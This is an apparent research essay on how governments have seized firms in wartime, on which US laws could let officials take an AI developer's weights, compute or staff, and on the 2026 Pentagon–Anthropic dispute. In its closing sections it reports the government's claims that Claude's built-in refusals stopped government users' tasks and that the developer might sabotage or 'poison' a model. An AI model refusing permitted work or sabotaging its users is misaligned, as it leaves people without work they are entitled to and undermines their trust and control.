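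Employers caused some of these disputes and unions caused others. Roosevelt had revived the War Labor Board to settle them, but it had no power to enforce its decisions. When either side defied it, the board referred the case to the president. Frankfurter records no stoppage in ten of the 51 cases. The S. A. Woods Machine Company in Boston, which made shells, refused to comply with a board ruling, but the union stayed at work because the board had assured it that the government would enforce the ruling. The Army took the plant in August 1942 while it was in full production.

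By November 1943 the Army was seizing leather tanneries near Salem, Massachusetts, that supplied pocketbook makers. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959) quotes a War Department official who admitted that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". The government wanted to stop strikes and protect the War Labor Board's authority. The War Department objected to taking the tanneries, and later some textile mills that made luxury goods, but the White House overruled it. Within two and a half years, a power first used to keep bombers in production had become a general way to enforce labour policy.

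The US government usually left existing managers in charge of the firms it seized. In one order, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let them continue "to the maximum degree possible". When a strike threatened the railways in December 1943, the Army seized them, made railway presidents colonels and put them in charge of seven regions. It returned the railways after 19 days. *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders 1877-1945* (Laurie and Cole, 1997) describes the wartime seizures as largely administrative, without large numbers of combat troops.

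Air Associates, an aircraft parts firm in New Jersey, was an exception. Time reported that 2,100 soldiers arrived in October 1941 with machine guns and fixed bayonets. At the War Department's urging, the directors replaced the president, who had refused to deal with the union, and the new management signed a contract with it in December. The Army left three days later. Production then fell behind again and recovered only when the old managers, who had been bad at labour relations but were better at making aircraft parts, regained control in April 1942.

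At S. A. Woods, the president and vice president owned a controlling interest and would not cooperate, so the Army had no board to pressure. It hired a Texan manufacturer of cotton machinery to run the plant in their place. The Army stayed for three years, well after it had stopped needing the shells, because another agency wanted the firm's woodworking machines and the War Department feared that closing the shell plant would also close the factory that made them.

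The eight seizures unconnected with labour usually followed complaints about the managers, such as late deliveries or high costs. At Triumph Explosives the problem was $1.4 million in apparent bribes to procurement officers. In all eight cases the government put in new directors, its own representatives or another contractor. Six of the eight lasted ten months or more. By Frankfurter's dates, about half of the labour seizures ended within three months, although the government kept the Toledo, Peoria and Western railway for three and a half years.

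Officials could also pressure individual workers with the draft. In 1941, Los Angeles draft boards began reclassifying the North American strikers so they could be called up. In December 1944 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, told boards to draft men under 38 who left an essential job or did not have one. The Army took in more than 12,000 men under this policy. It had planned to release them to war industry, but Fairchild and Grossman report that it sent none and that many were unfit for any useful service. The threat may have kept some people at work, but turnover in war jobs remained very high.

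### Montgomery Ward

The most controversial seizure was of Montgomery Ward, a retailer that by 1943 had 600 stores, a huge mail-order business and 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested trade unions and Roosevelt's New Deal. According to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020), Avery accepted a War Labor Board settlement in 1942 only after Roosevelt personally ordered it. When the contract ran out a year later, Avery refused to renew it, arguing that the union no longer represented most of the Chicago workers. The workers went on strike on 12 April 1944.

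Montgomery Ward's lawyers argued that a shop was not part of the war effort, so the board had no authority over it. Attorney General Francis Biddle pointed out that the company had claimed to be part of the war effort when it wanted scarce goods, and had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings that way. Biddle also thought that the president could seize the company in wartime even without a statute.

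Roosevelt signed the order on 25 April. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had protested that the Army should not have to "sell women's panties over the counter of a store", so the Commerce Department got the job, but it still needed soldiers. On 27 April Avery refused to leave the office, and Biddle told the troops to remove him. Two soldiers carried him out with his arms folded, and a photograph of the scene appeared on front pages across the country.

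According to the American Heritage Center (2018), the Commerce Department ran the company in name for the next two weeks, while Avery managed most of its business by telephone. A Gallup poll found that about 60 per cent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake, and the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate. The union won a new election, and the government returned the company on 9 May.

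Avery kept defying the board. Later that May, the government seized the company's factory in Springfield, Illinois. At the end of December, after a strike in Detroit, it seized the company's operations in nine cities. This time the Army took charge, and its officers took the company's records, dismissed store managers and senior supervisors, and occupied sites outside the dispute because the disputed sites could not operate without them. A district court then ruled the seizure illegal, and the Army did little to give the union what the board had ordered, for fear of damaging its appeal. An appeals court reversed the ruling in June 1945.

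On 18 October 1945 the government returned everything it had seized, and Avery regained control of the company. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the seizure had been lawful. Most of the union's demands were in force by the time of the return, but achieving this had taken two seizures of the head office, about ten months of military management and the removal of much of the senior staff.

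### The Manhattan Project and its contractors

In the Manhattan Project, the Army built the atomic bomb mostly through contracts with willing firms and universities. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California was the contractor for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Even so, people who expect a state takeover of AI often compare it to the project.

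In late 1942 General Groves persuaded DuPont to design, build and run the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, although the company had good reasons to refuse. It knew little nuclear physics, its executives thought the plan might well fail, and Senate hearings in the 1930s had portrayed it as a war profiteer. DuPont asked for its costs and a fee of $1, unlike Smith & Wesson, which had not chosen the dollar it ended up with in 1918. DuPont also gave the patents to the government and planned to leave the business after the war.

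Under this arrangement, DuPont gave Groves engineering judgement as well as labour and materials. An unwilling contractor could have withheld that judgement and built the reactor exactly as ordered. The physicists' design had about 1,500 fuel channels, and DuPont's engineers insisted on room for about 500 more, which some of the physicists considered a waste of time. The first large reactor shut itself down soon after it started up in September 1944, because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons. Loading the extra channels gave the reactor enough power to overcome the problem.

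The scientists had some bargaining power too. Groves intended to put the Los Alamos staff in uniform, but the laboratory stayed civilian after Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists its leaders badly wanted, objected. The authorities also let Joseph Rotblat leave in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had no serious bomb project.

Coercion played a limited part in the project. The Army condemned land at Oak Ridge and Hanford, moved thousands of residents off it, and assigned conscripts with technical training to the laboratories. Groves drafted a letter asking for the internment of Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but Stimson would not sign it.

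The state monopoly came after the bomb, when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which would own all fissionable material and, with small exceptions for research, the plants that made it. The Act barred patents on atomic weapons and made information about them secret from the moment it came into existence, even if the person who produced it had never worked for the government. It also ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

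Companies continued to run the plants. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford, and the University of California stayed at Los Alamos. From 1954, Congress let private firms own reactors under licence.

This was the most complete American takeover of a technology. Industry put up little resistance because the government had paid for the plants and already owned them, so there was almost nothing to expropriate. An equivalent law for AI would have to deal with companies that have shareholders, customers and very large debts.

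### The Soviet prison design bureaus

The Soviet secret police held engineers in prison design offices, which inmates called *sharashkas*. An early one dates from 1929, when the police arrested the aircraft designer Nikolai Polikarpov and others for supposed sabotage and set them to work on a fighter. The fighter flew in 1930, and Polikarpov was free again in 1931.

The method spread during Stalin's purges. The police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, in October 1937 and eventually put him in charge of a team of fellow prisoners in Moscow. There he designed the Tu-2 bomber, which first flew in January 1941. He was released that July, after the German invasion.

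Interrogators beat the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev after his arrest in June 1938, and he spent months at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the Soviet Far East, where he nearly died. He was back in Moscow by 1940 and joined Tupolev's prison bureau, then worked on rocket boosters for aircraft at another prison bureau in Kazan. The authorities freed him in 1944 and sent him to Germany a year later to study the V-2. He went on to lead the programme that launched Sputnik.

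These bureaus produced good aircraft. Their inmates had a stronger reason to work than the German specialists on Lake Seliger, because a Soviet prisoner whose aircraft flew well might go home. But Tupolev had been designing successful aircraft for over a decade before his arrest, so his prison work should be compared with what he would have done in his own office. The arrests also did damage that the bureaus could not repair. The police shot the director and the chief engineer of Korolev's rocket institute in January 1938, and Korolev did little work on long-range rockets for about seven years.

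### Patterns and exceptions

Labour disputes and refused orders explain most American seizures, but they do little to explain those in which the government wanted the asset for itself. The Navy took radio because it was useful in war, and the government took the carpet mill because the building was suitable. The Soviet arrests followed invented political charges, so an engineer could not avoid arrest by obeying orders. For AI developers, a refused order is probably a more relevant trigger than a labour dispute, because unhappy researchers can resign more easily than organise a strike.

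Even in wartime, seizures were rare compared with the disputes that could have led to them. American workers went on strike more than 14,000 times between Pearl Harbor and the Japanese surrender, or about 300 times for each labour seizure on Frankfurter's list. The threat of seizure mattered more often than this ratio implies. Hanna cites John Ohly, who wrote the government's study of the seizures, as saying that about 20 more were narrowly averted in the last months of the war.

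Managers tended to keep their jobs if they cooperated and the government's dispute was with someone else. They lost their jobs when they defied an order or failed to deliver, as at S. A. Woods and eventually Montgomery Ward. A developer that refused to supply a model would be in the same position as those firms, so the railway presidents who became colonels are a misleading precedent.

Takeovers were more severe when companies had foreign owners. During the Second World War the US government took over 17 American companies with German, Japanese or other foreign owners. It replaced most of the board at many of them and the president at five. Hanna calculates that it kept these companies for a median of seven years, and it did not sell General Aniline & Film, a chemical firm, until 1965. The companies performed quite well financially under government ownership, so there was little pressure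 to sell them quickly.

American owners usually got their property back. They had allies in Congress, and the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 required the government to return a plant within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency. The end of the war also removed the reason for keeping plants, and the Army returned many of those it still held within weeks of the Japanese surrender. Atomic energy stayed under state control because the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued and no private owner was waiting to reclaim it. An AI developer's owners would ask for it back, but competition with China could give the government a reason to refuse for much longer than four years.

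## What does US law let the government take?

From 1943, Roosevelt's plant seizures rested mainly on the War Labor Disputes Act, which lapsed after the war. A president who wanted to take control of an AI developer now would have to rely on powers that Congress wrote for factories, radio stations and foreign assets. Several of these powers let the government take chips and buildings, at least temporarily. It is unsettled whether any of them covers model weights, and none lets a president take ownership of an American-owned developer by order.

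### The Defense Production Act

Officials would probably try the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) first, because it requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. Under Title I, the president only has to judge that an order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

The mildest use of Title I of the Defense Production Act is a priority order, which moves the government ahead of a company's other customers. Rozenshtein regards this power as well established, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks appropriate. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since, except during the coronavirus pandemic.

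Allocation mainly threatens a developer's compute. Officials could order a cloud company to give a block of chips to the Pentagon or to a competing developer. To control the supply of chips across the whole civilian market, the president would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Title I does not apply to staff, because it excludes employment contracts. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, which is negligible for a large developer, but also by up to a year in prison.

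Title II of the Act used to let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities when the need was immediate and other means had failed. The president set the compensation, and an owner who rejected the amount received 75 per cent of it and could sue for the rest. Congress let this title expire in 1953, along with the powers to set prices and settle labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

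Title I may soon expire too. The stopgap budget law of September 2026 moved the DPA's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). A bill in Congress would extend the Act by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*), but by the end of November Congress had not passed even another stopgap (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The DPA has lapsed briefly before, in October and November 2025.

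### Can the Act compel a model that the company does not sell?

James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented the main disagreement, which is over whether the government can force a company to accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, say it can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it did not.

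The regulations partly support Baker. A company may normally reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine also favours the narrow reading, because it makes judges sceptical when officials claim a vast power based on ambiguous words. Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, also supports that reading. It lets the president order products that a firm usually makes or is "capable of" making, but only when the country is at war or war is imminent. If the DPA already covered both kinds of product in peacetime, that condition would have little effect.

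Supporters of the broad reading can answer that the DPA is explicitly a law for directing the economy, so a judge should not be surprised that it authorizes compulsion. They can also cite its definition of services, which includes developing critical technology.

How much this matters depends on what the government demands. If it wants the same model under a contract without the developer's usage restrictions, officials would call this the same product on new terms, while the developer would reply that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither argument is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case because the allocation power is so broad.

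The government's case is weaker if it wants the developer to retrain the model, since a retrained model looks like a new product. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, so the DPA would give the government a stronger legal basis than it had then.

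A demand for a copy of the weights probably falls between these two. The weights already exist, and the DPA's definition of materials covers products and some technical information. But a developer that sells only access to its models could reject the order on the grounds that it does not sell the weights.

### Taking possession of plants

Two statutes still let the president seize a company's facility if the company refuses to fill a government order.

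The Military Selective Service Act, better known as the draft law, lets the president take over a company's facilities even in peacetime. If the company refuses a government order, the president may take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and run it through a government agency. The order must be for articles or materials that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A general-purpose chatbot does not fit that description, though a version built for the military might.

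The Title 10 counterpart goes back to a 1916 law and covers a wider range of goods, including "necessary supplies" for the armed forces. Its main restraint is that the government can use it only when war is under way or imminent. Both statutes require fair compensation and allow up to three years in prison for refusing an order.

A data centre could plausibly count as a facility under the draft law. But the president may seize only the facilities of the company that refused an order, and many developers rent their compute. If Anthropic refused an order, these clauses alone would not let the government take over an Amazon data centre. The government would have to place an order with Amazon, which might well fill it.

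### Emergency powers, exports and networks

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a president could use IEEPA to stop a developer from moving money, equipment or weights overseas. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 against using IEEPA for tariffs, but Redwood Research thinks the ruling matters little here because a freeze is a prohibition rather than a tax.

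Most large developers have some foreign investors, so officials might try to freeze a developer's US property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an American-incorporated charity because foreigners had the beneficial interest in its property. Applying that reasoning to a company with a few foreign minority shareholders would stretch it a long way. Even if a court allowed it, a freeze would only stop the developer from using its property, and would not let the government use it. IEEPA allows confiscation only after an attack or during armed hostilities, and only from foreigners who took part or helped.

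Export controls are quicker. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends an item abroad, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, it has regularly sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

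In June 2026 Commerce used such a letter to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, then withdrew the controls after 18 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter covered the company's own foreign employees. Unlike the DPA, this power can therefore bar foreign employees from the model they work on, though it cannot make them work.

The legal basis for the controls is less secure than their speed suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule that lets Commerce tell a company that specific exports need a licence. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a company has exported anything when a model in America answers a prompt from abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce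 Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights never leave the country. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether Commerce would use the consultation process in the 2018 export law if it extended the controls to other developers. That law exempts most export decisions from ordinary administrative review, so a developer challenging one usually has to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

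Once the president proclaims a state or threat of war, section 706 of the Communications Act lets the government close any wire communication facility, remove its equipment, or use and control it in return for compensation. For radio, any national emergency is enough. The section clearly covers the cables that connect a data centre to its customers. It is harder to apply to the computers inside the data centre, although the Act's definition of wire communication includes services incidental to transmission. The government could use section 706 to stop a model from serving the public, but that would not give it the weights.

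### Owners, patents and shares

Foreign-investment review lets the president block an investment that threatens national security, or order the investor to sell. It is one of the few parts of the DPA that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Courts largely cannot review the president's decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) an appeals court held that the government must show the investor the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

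The government does not receive the shares the investor sells. It can, however, bargain for control as a condition of approving a deal. In 2025 Nippon Steel got permission to buy U.S. Steel only after giving the government a golden share with a veto over matters such as moving the headquarters. The government could not bargain this way with a developer that had no foreign deal to approve.

The government also has the right to use any patented invention, or let its contractors use it, without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for compensation but cannot get an injunction. A developer therefore could not use its patents to stop the government from building a competing model. But this right does not require the developer to hand over files, and developers keep most of their important technology secret instead of patenting it.

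Forced transfers of American-owned shares have the weakest legal basis. In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, Press (2026) found that the Pentagon had taken stakes in suppliers without stating a legal basis, and that its likely justifications fail. In 2008 the insurer AIG gave the government nearly 80 per cent of its equity in return for a rescue loan. A trial court ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but it awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the claim, ruling that the shareholder who sued had no right to bring it. A developer in financial trouble might therefore lose much of its equity to the government with little chance of getting it back.

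| Power | Trigger | Weights | Compute | Staff | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Finding that the order promotes national defence | Disputed | Yes, by allocation | No | No |
| Draft law, plant clause | Refused order for military-only articles | Doubtful | Yes, if the refusing company owns it | No | Possession only |
| Title 10, plant clause | Refused order, in war or when war is imminent | Doubtful | Yes, if the refusing company owns it | No | Possession only |
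| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Freeze only | Freeze only | No | Only property of foreign attackers |
| Export controls | Licence requirement, by rule or letter | Can block transfer | Can keep chips in the country | Can bar foreign staff from a model | No |
| Section 706 | Proclaimed war or threat of war (for wires) | No | Network links; data centres arguable | No | Temporary control |
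| Foreign-investment review | Foreign deal that threatens security | No | No | No | Can make a foreign investor sell |
| Patent use | None | No | No | No | No |

### Youngstown

A president whose statutes did not stretch far enough might claim power directly from the Constitution, as Truman did with the steel mills.

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. President Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which recommended a pay rise. The companies refused to pay it unless the government let them raise prices. The union called a strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them for the United States.

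Truman had other options. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but he had already obtained a longer delay by sending the dispute to the board. The DPA's requisition title and the draft law's plant clause were also still in force. The government admitted it had not met the conditions of either, and called the DPA procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

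The companies obeyed under protest and sued. One judge refused them a temporary restraining order on 9 April. Another, David Pine, ruled for them on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to stop a labour dispute. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

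Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authority of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events.
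3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws for taking property and Truman had not followed them. Congress had also rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947.

If a president seized an AI developer, the government would argue that Title I put the seizure in the first category or, failing that, that the seizure belonged in the second because Congress had never considered AI. The developer would argue for the third. The expiry of the requisition title helps the developer's case, but the surviving plant clauses help it more, because the president would be ignoring the conditions Congress attached to them.

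*Youngstown* leaves some room for emergency seizure. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had laid down procedures for such a crisis. Where Congress had not, he thought the president could act if the situation was grave enough. Counting the three dissenters, four justices accepted some emergency power. The ruling also restrains only a president acting without Congress. jhallard assumes that a sufficiently motivated government would rewrite the law, and a frightened Congress could do so within days.

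### What would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but does not forbid the taking. The government can pay afterwards, so an owner who can sue for compensation usually cannot get an injunction based on the clause alone.

The standard measure of compensation is fair market value at the time of the taking, or what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Courts base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. They also exclude any price increase caused by the government's own urgent demand, so danger to the country would not entitle a developer to a higher price.

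Compensation for a listed company would naturally start from the share price just before news of the seizure leaked. Lawyers would then argue about a premium for control and whether fear of seizure had already lowered the price. If the company were still private, much would depend on forecasts. Suppose a developer expects to generate $20 billion in cash next year and investors want a 10 per cent return. If the cash grows at 6 per cent a year for ever, the company is worth $20 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.06), or $500 billion. At 5 per cent growth it is worth $400 billion, so a disagreement over one percentage point would change the valuation by $100 billion. Interest would also accumulate while the case went on. The estate of the Penn Central railway settled for about $2.1 billion some five years after its lines went to Conrail in 1976.

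The government owes less compensation when it takes less. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had occupied an Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owner for the temporary loss of its customers as well as rent for the plant. If officials only copied a developer's weights, the developer would still have its own copy and its business. It would probably have a claim, because the Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), but a court might award only the equivalent of a licence fee. The developer's customers would have a weaker claim, because when the government requisitioned a steel company's output in the First World War, the Court held that it owed nothing to a buyer who lost a valuable contract as a result.

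The government can regulate a developer without paying compensation. An export order that deprives a developer of its foreign customers is usually not a taking, even if it destroys a large part of the company's value. A government that mainly wants control therefore has a financial reason to issue orders rather than take ownership.

### Speech and forced labour

A developer ordered to retrain its model could argue that its training decisions are editorial choices, and that the government is compelling it to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The argument is weaker for a developer that only has to hand over a copy of its model, since it would not be expressing anything new.

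The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944) the Supreme Court described the right to change employers as the worker's defence against oppressive conditions. A president can seize the laboratory, but its researchers may still resign. They could not take the weights or trade secrets with them, and the government could prosecute anyone who sabotaged the systems before leaving.

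Conscription is the main exception, because the courts do not treat military service as involuntary servitude. But the power to draft people expired in 1973, so Congress would have to pass a new law before the president could conscript researchers. Researchers who were already military reservists could be called up without a new law.

### An order for Halden's weights

Suppose that Halden, the hypothetical developer, has a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. After a cyberattack shuts down part of the power grid, the president orders Halden to give the Pentagon a full copy of the model's weights within three hours. Congress has passed no new statute.

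The order would probably cite the compelled-contract and allocation powers in Title I of the DPA, along with the president's authority as commander in chief. Commerce might send an "is informed" letter at the same time to keep the model away from foreign nationals. If the DPA had lapsed, the government would have to rely on the plant clauses. It would need to show that the weights were military articles or necessary supplies, and would gain only the right to occupy a facility after Halden refused.

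Rozenshtein and Bullock expect a company in this position to comply under protest, because refusing is a crime, and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. That makes sense when the government demands access to a service, because a judge can order the access ended. It is a bad plan when the government demands model weights, because two terabytes take less than half an hour to copy over a ten-gigabit connection and the transfer would finish before a judge had read the company's request.

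Halden would do better to refuse and go to court that night, though its executives would risk prosecution. The government could then ask a judge to enforce the order, and the hearing would happen before the copying. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a business must normally get a chance at neutral review before officials punish it for refusing an administrative search. The government would answer that the emergency left no time for that review.

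The judge would ask whether Halden was likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and where the public interest lay. Halden has a good argument on harm, because a lost secret cannot be restored. Its argument on the public interest is poor during the blackout, and a judge's refusal to intervene on the first day of the steel seizure is not an encouraging precedent. A restraining order would last about two weeks unless extended, and the government could ask higher courts to suspend it within hours.

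If officials already had the copy, a court could order them to stop using it, surrender it and swear that they had deleted every duplicate. The court would have little means of checking compliance on classified networks. It also could not undo what the Pentagon had learned from running the model, or easily trace other models that Pentagon contractors had trained on the outputs. Halden could not regain exclusive possession of the weights the way the steel companies regained their mills.

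Halden might also struggle to get paid. A claim for compensation normally depends on the official having had authority to take the property, and Black noted in *Youngstown* that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners can recover payment for unlawful seizures. If Halden proved that the president had no power to take the weights, it could weaken its claim for compensation.

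## What has the US government already done to AI developers?

No US official is publicly known to have ordered a developer to hand over its model weights, as the president does in the Halden example. But officials came fairly close in 2026, when they threatened Anthropic with an order to supply its model on their terms, told its customers to drop it, and made it withdraw two products.

The government's first demand on developers was much milder. In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which used the DPA to make developers report very large training runs, safety test results and the measures protecting their weights. This was legal compulsion, but it was less severe than compelled access because officials learned about the models but could not use or stop them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters.

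### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and for more than a year the relationship was good. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

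Anthropic gave military users looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software finds and attacks a target without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

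In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. He also objected that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, in which case a promise to stay within the law would not rule out much.

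Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spent three months trading emails and draft wording. Michael later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits at a December meeting, but only if the military called the company in real time to ask for one. A defence official would understandably find that unacceptable. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

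On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had plenty of other suppliers and that none of them would have a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the DPA and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

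Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to compel access to Claude. This could have become compelled production if Claude had needed retraining before it would do the work. The judge later pointed out that Hegseth's alternatives contradicted each other, since a DPA order would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

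### The ban and the boycott

About an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, including the Pentagon, got six months to phase it out. Trump also threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying them during that time, warning that if the company was unhelpful, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences.

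Hegseth's own post went further, barring every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. Read literally, the post would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host most of Anthropic's compute, choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers. That could have shut Anthropic down, which makes the post the most dangerous action any US official has attempted against a frontier developer so far.

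On 3 March Hegseth made the designation official under a military procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

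Many agencies stopped using Claude within days. One Anthropic partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

None of this was seizure. The government took nothing from Anthropic and told it to stop supplying. In 1942, by contrast, the Army took over S. A. Woods, a Boston shell maker, because it needed the factory's shells. The Pentagon had other AI suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours.

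### Two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had not given the company a hearing first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott.

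The government's technical case had mostly collapsed by then. Michael had first sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, and the government did not explain why these tests would miss the poisoning. Officials were also negotiating for access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

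Anthropic lost on one claim that matters for future cases. It argued, citing the *Youngstown* steel decision, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using Claude, but Lin held that the company had not shown this. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2018 Act separately, because Congress sends those cases straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The court ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds refusals into the model, and these had stopped government users from completing tasks more than once. There had also been a dispute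 over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way.

The courts disagree partly because the two statutes are worded differently. The older one covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain requests is hard to call an adversary, but the broader wording might well cover it.

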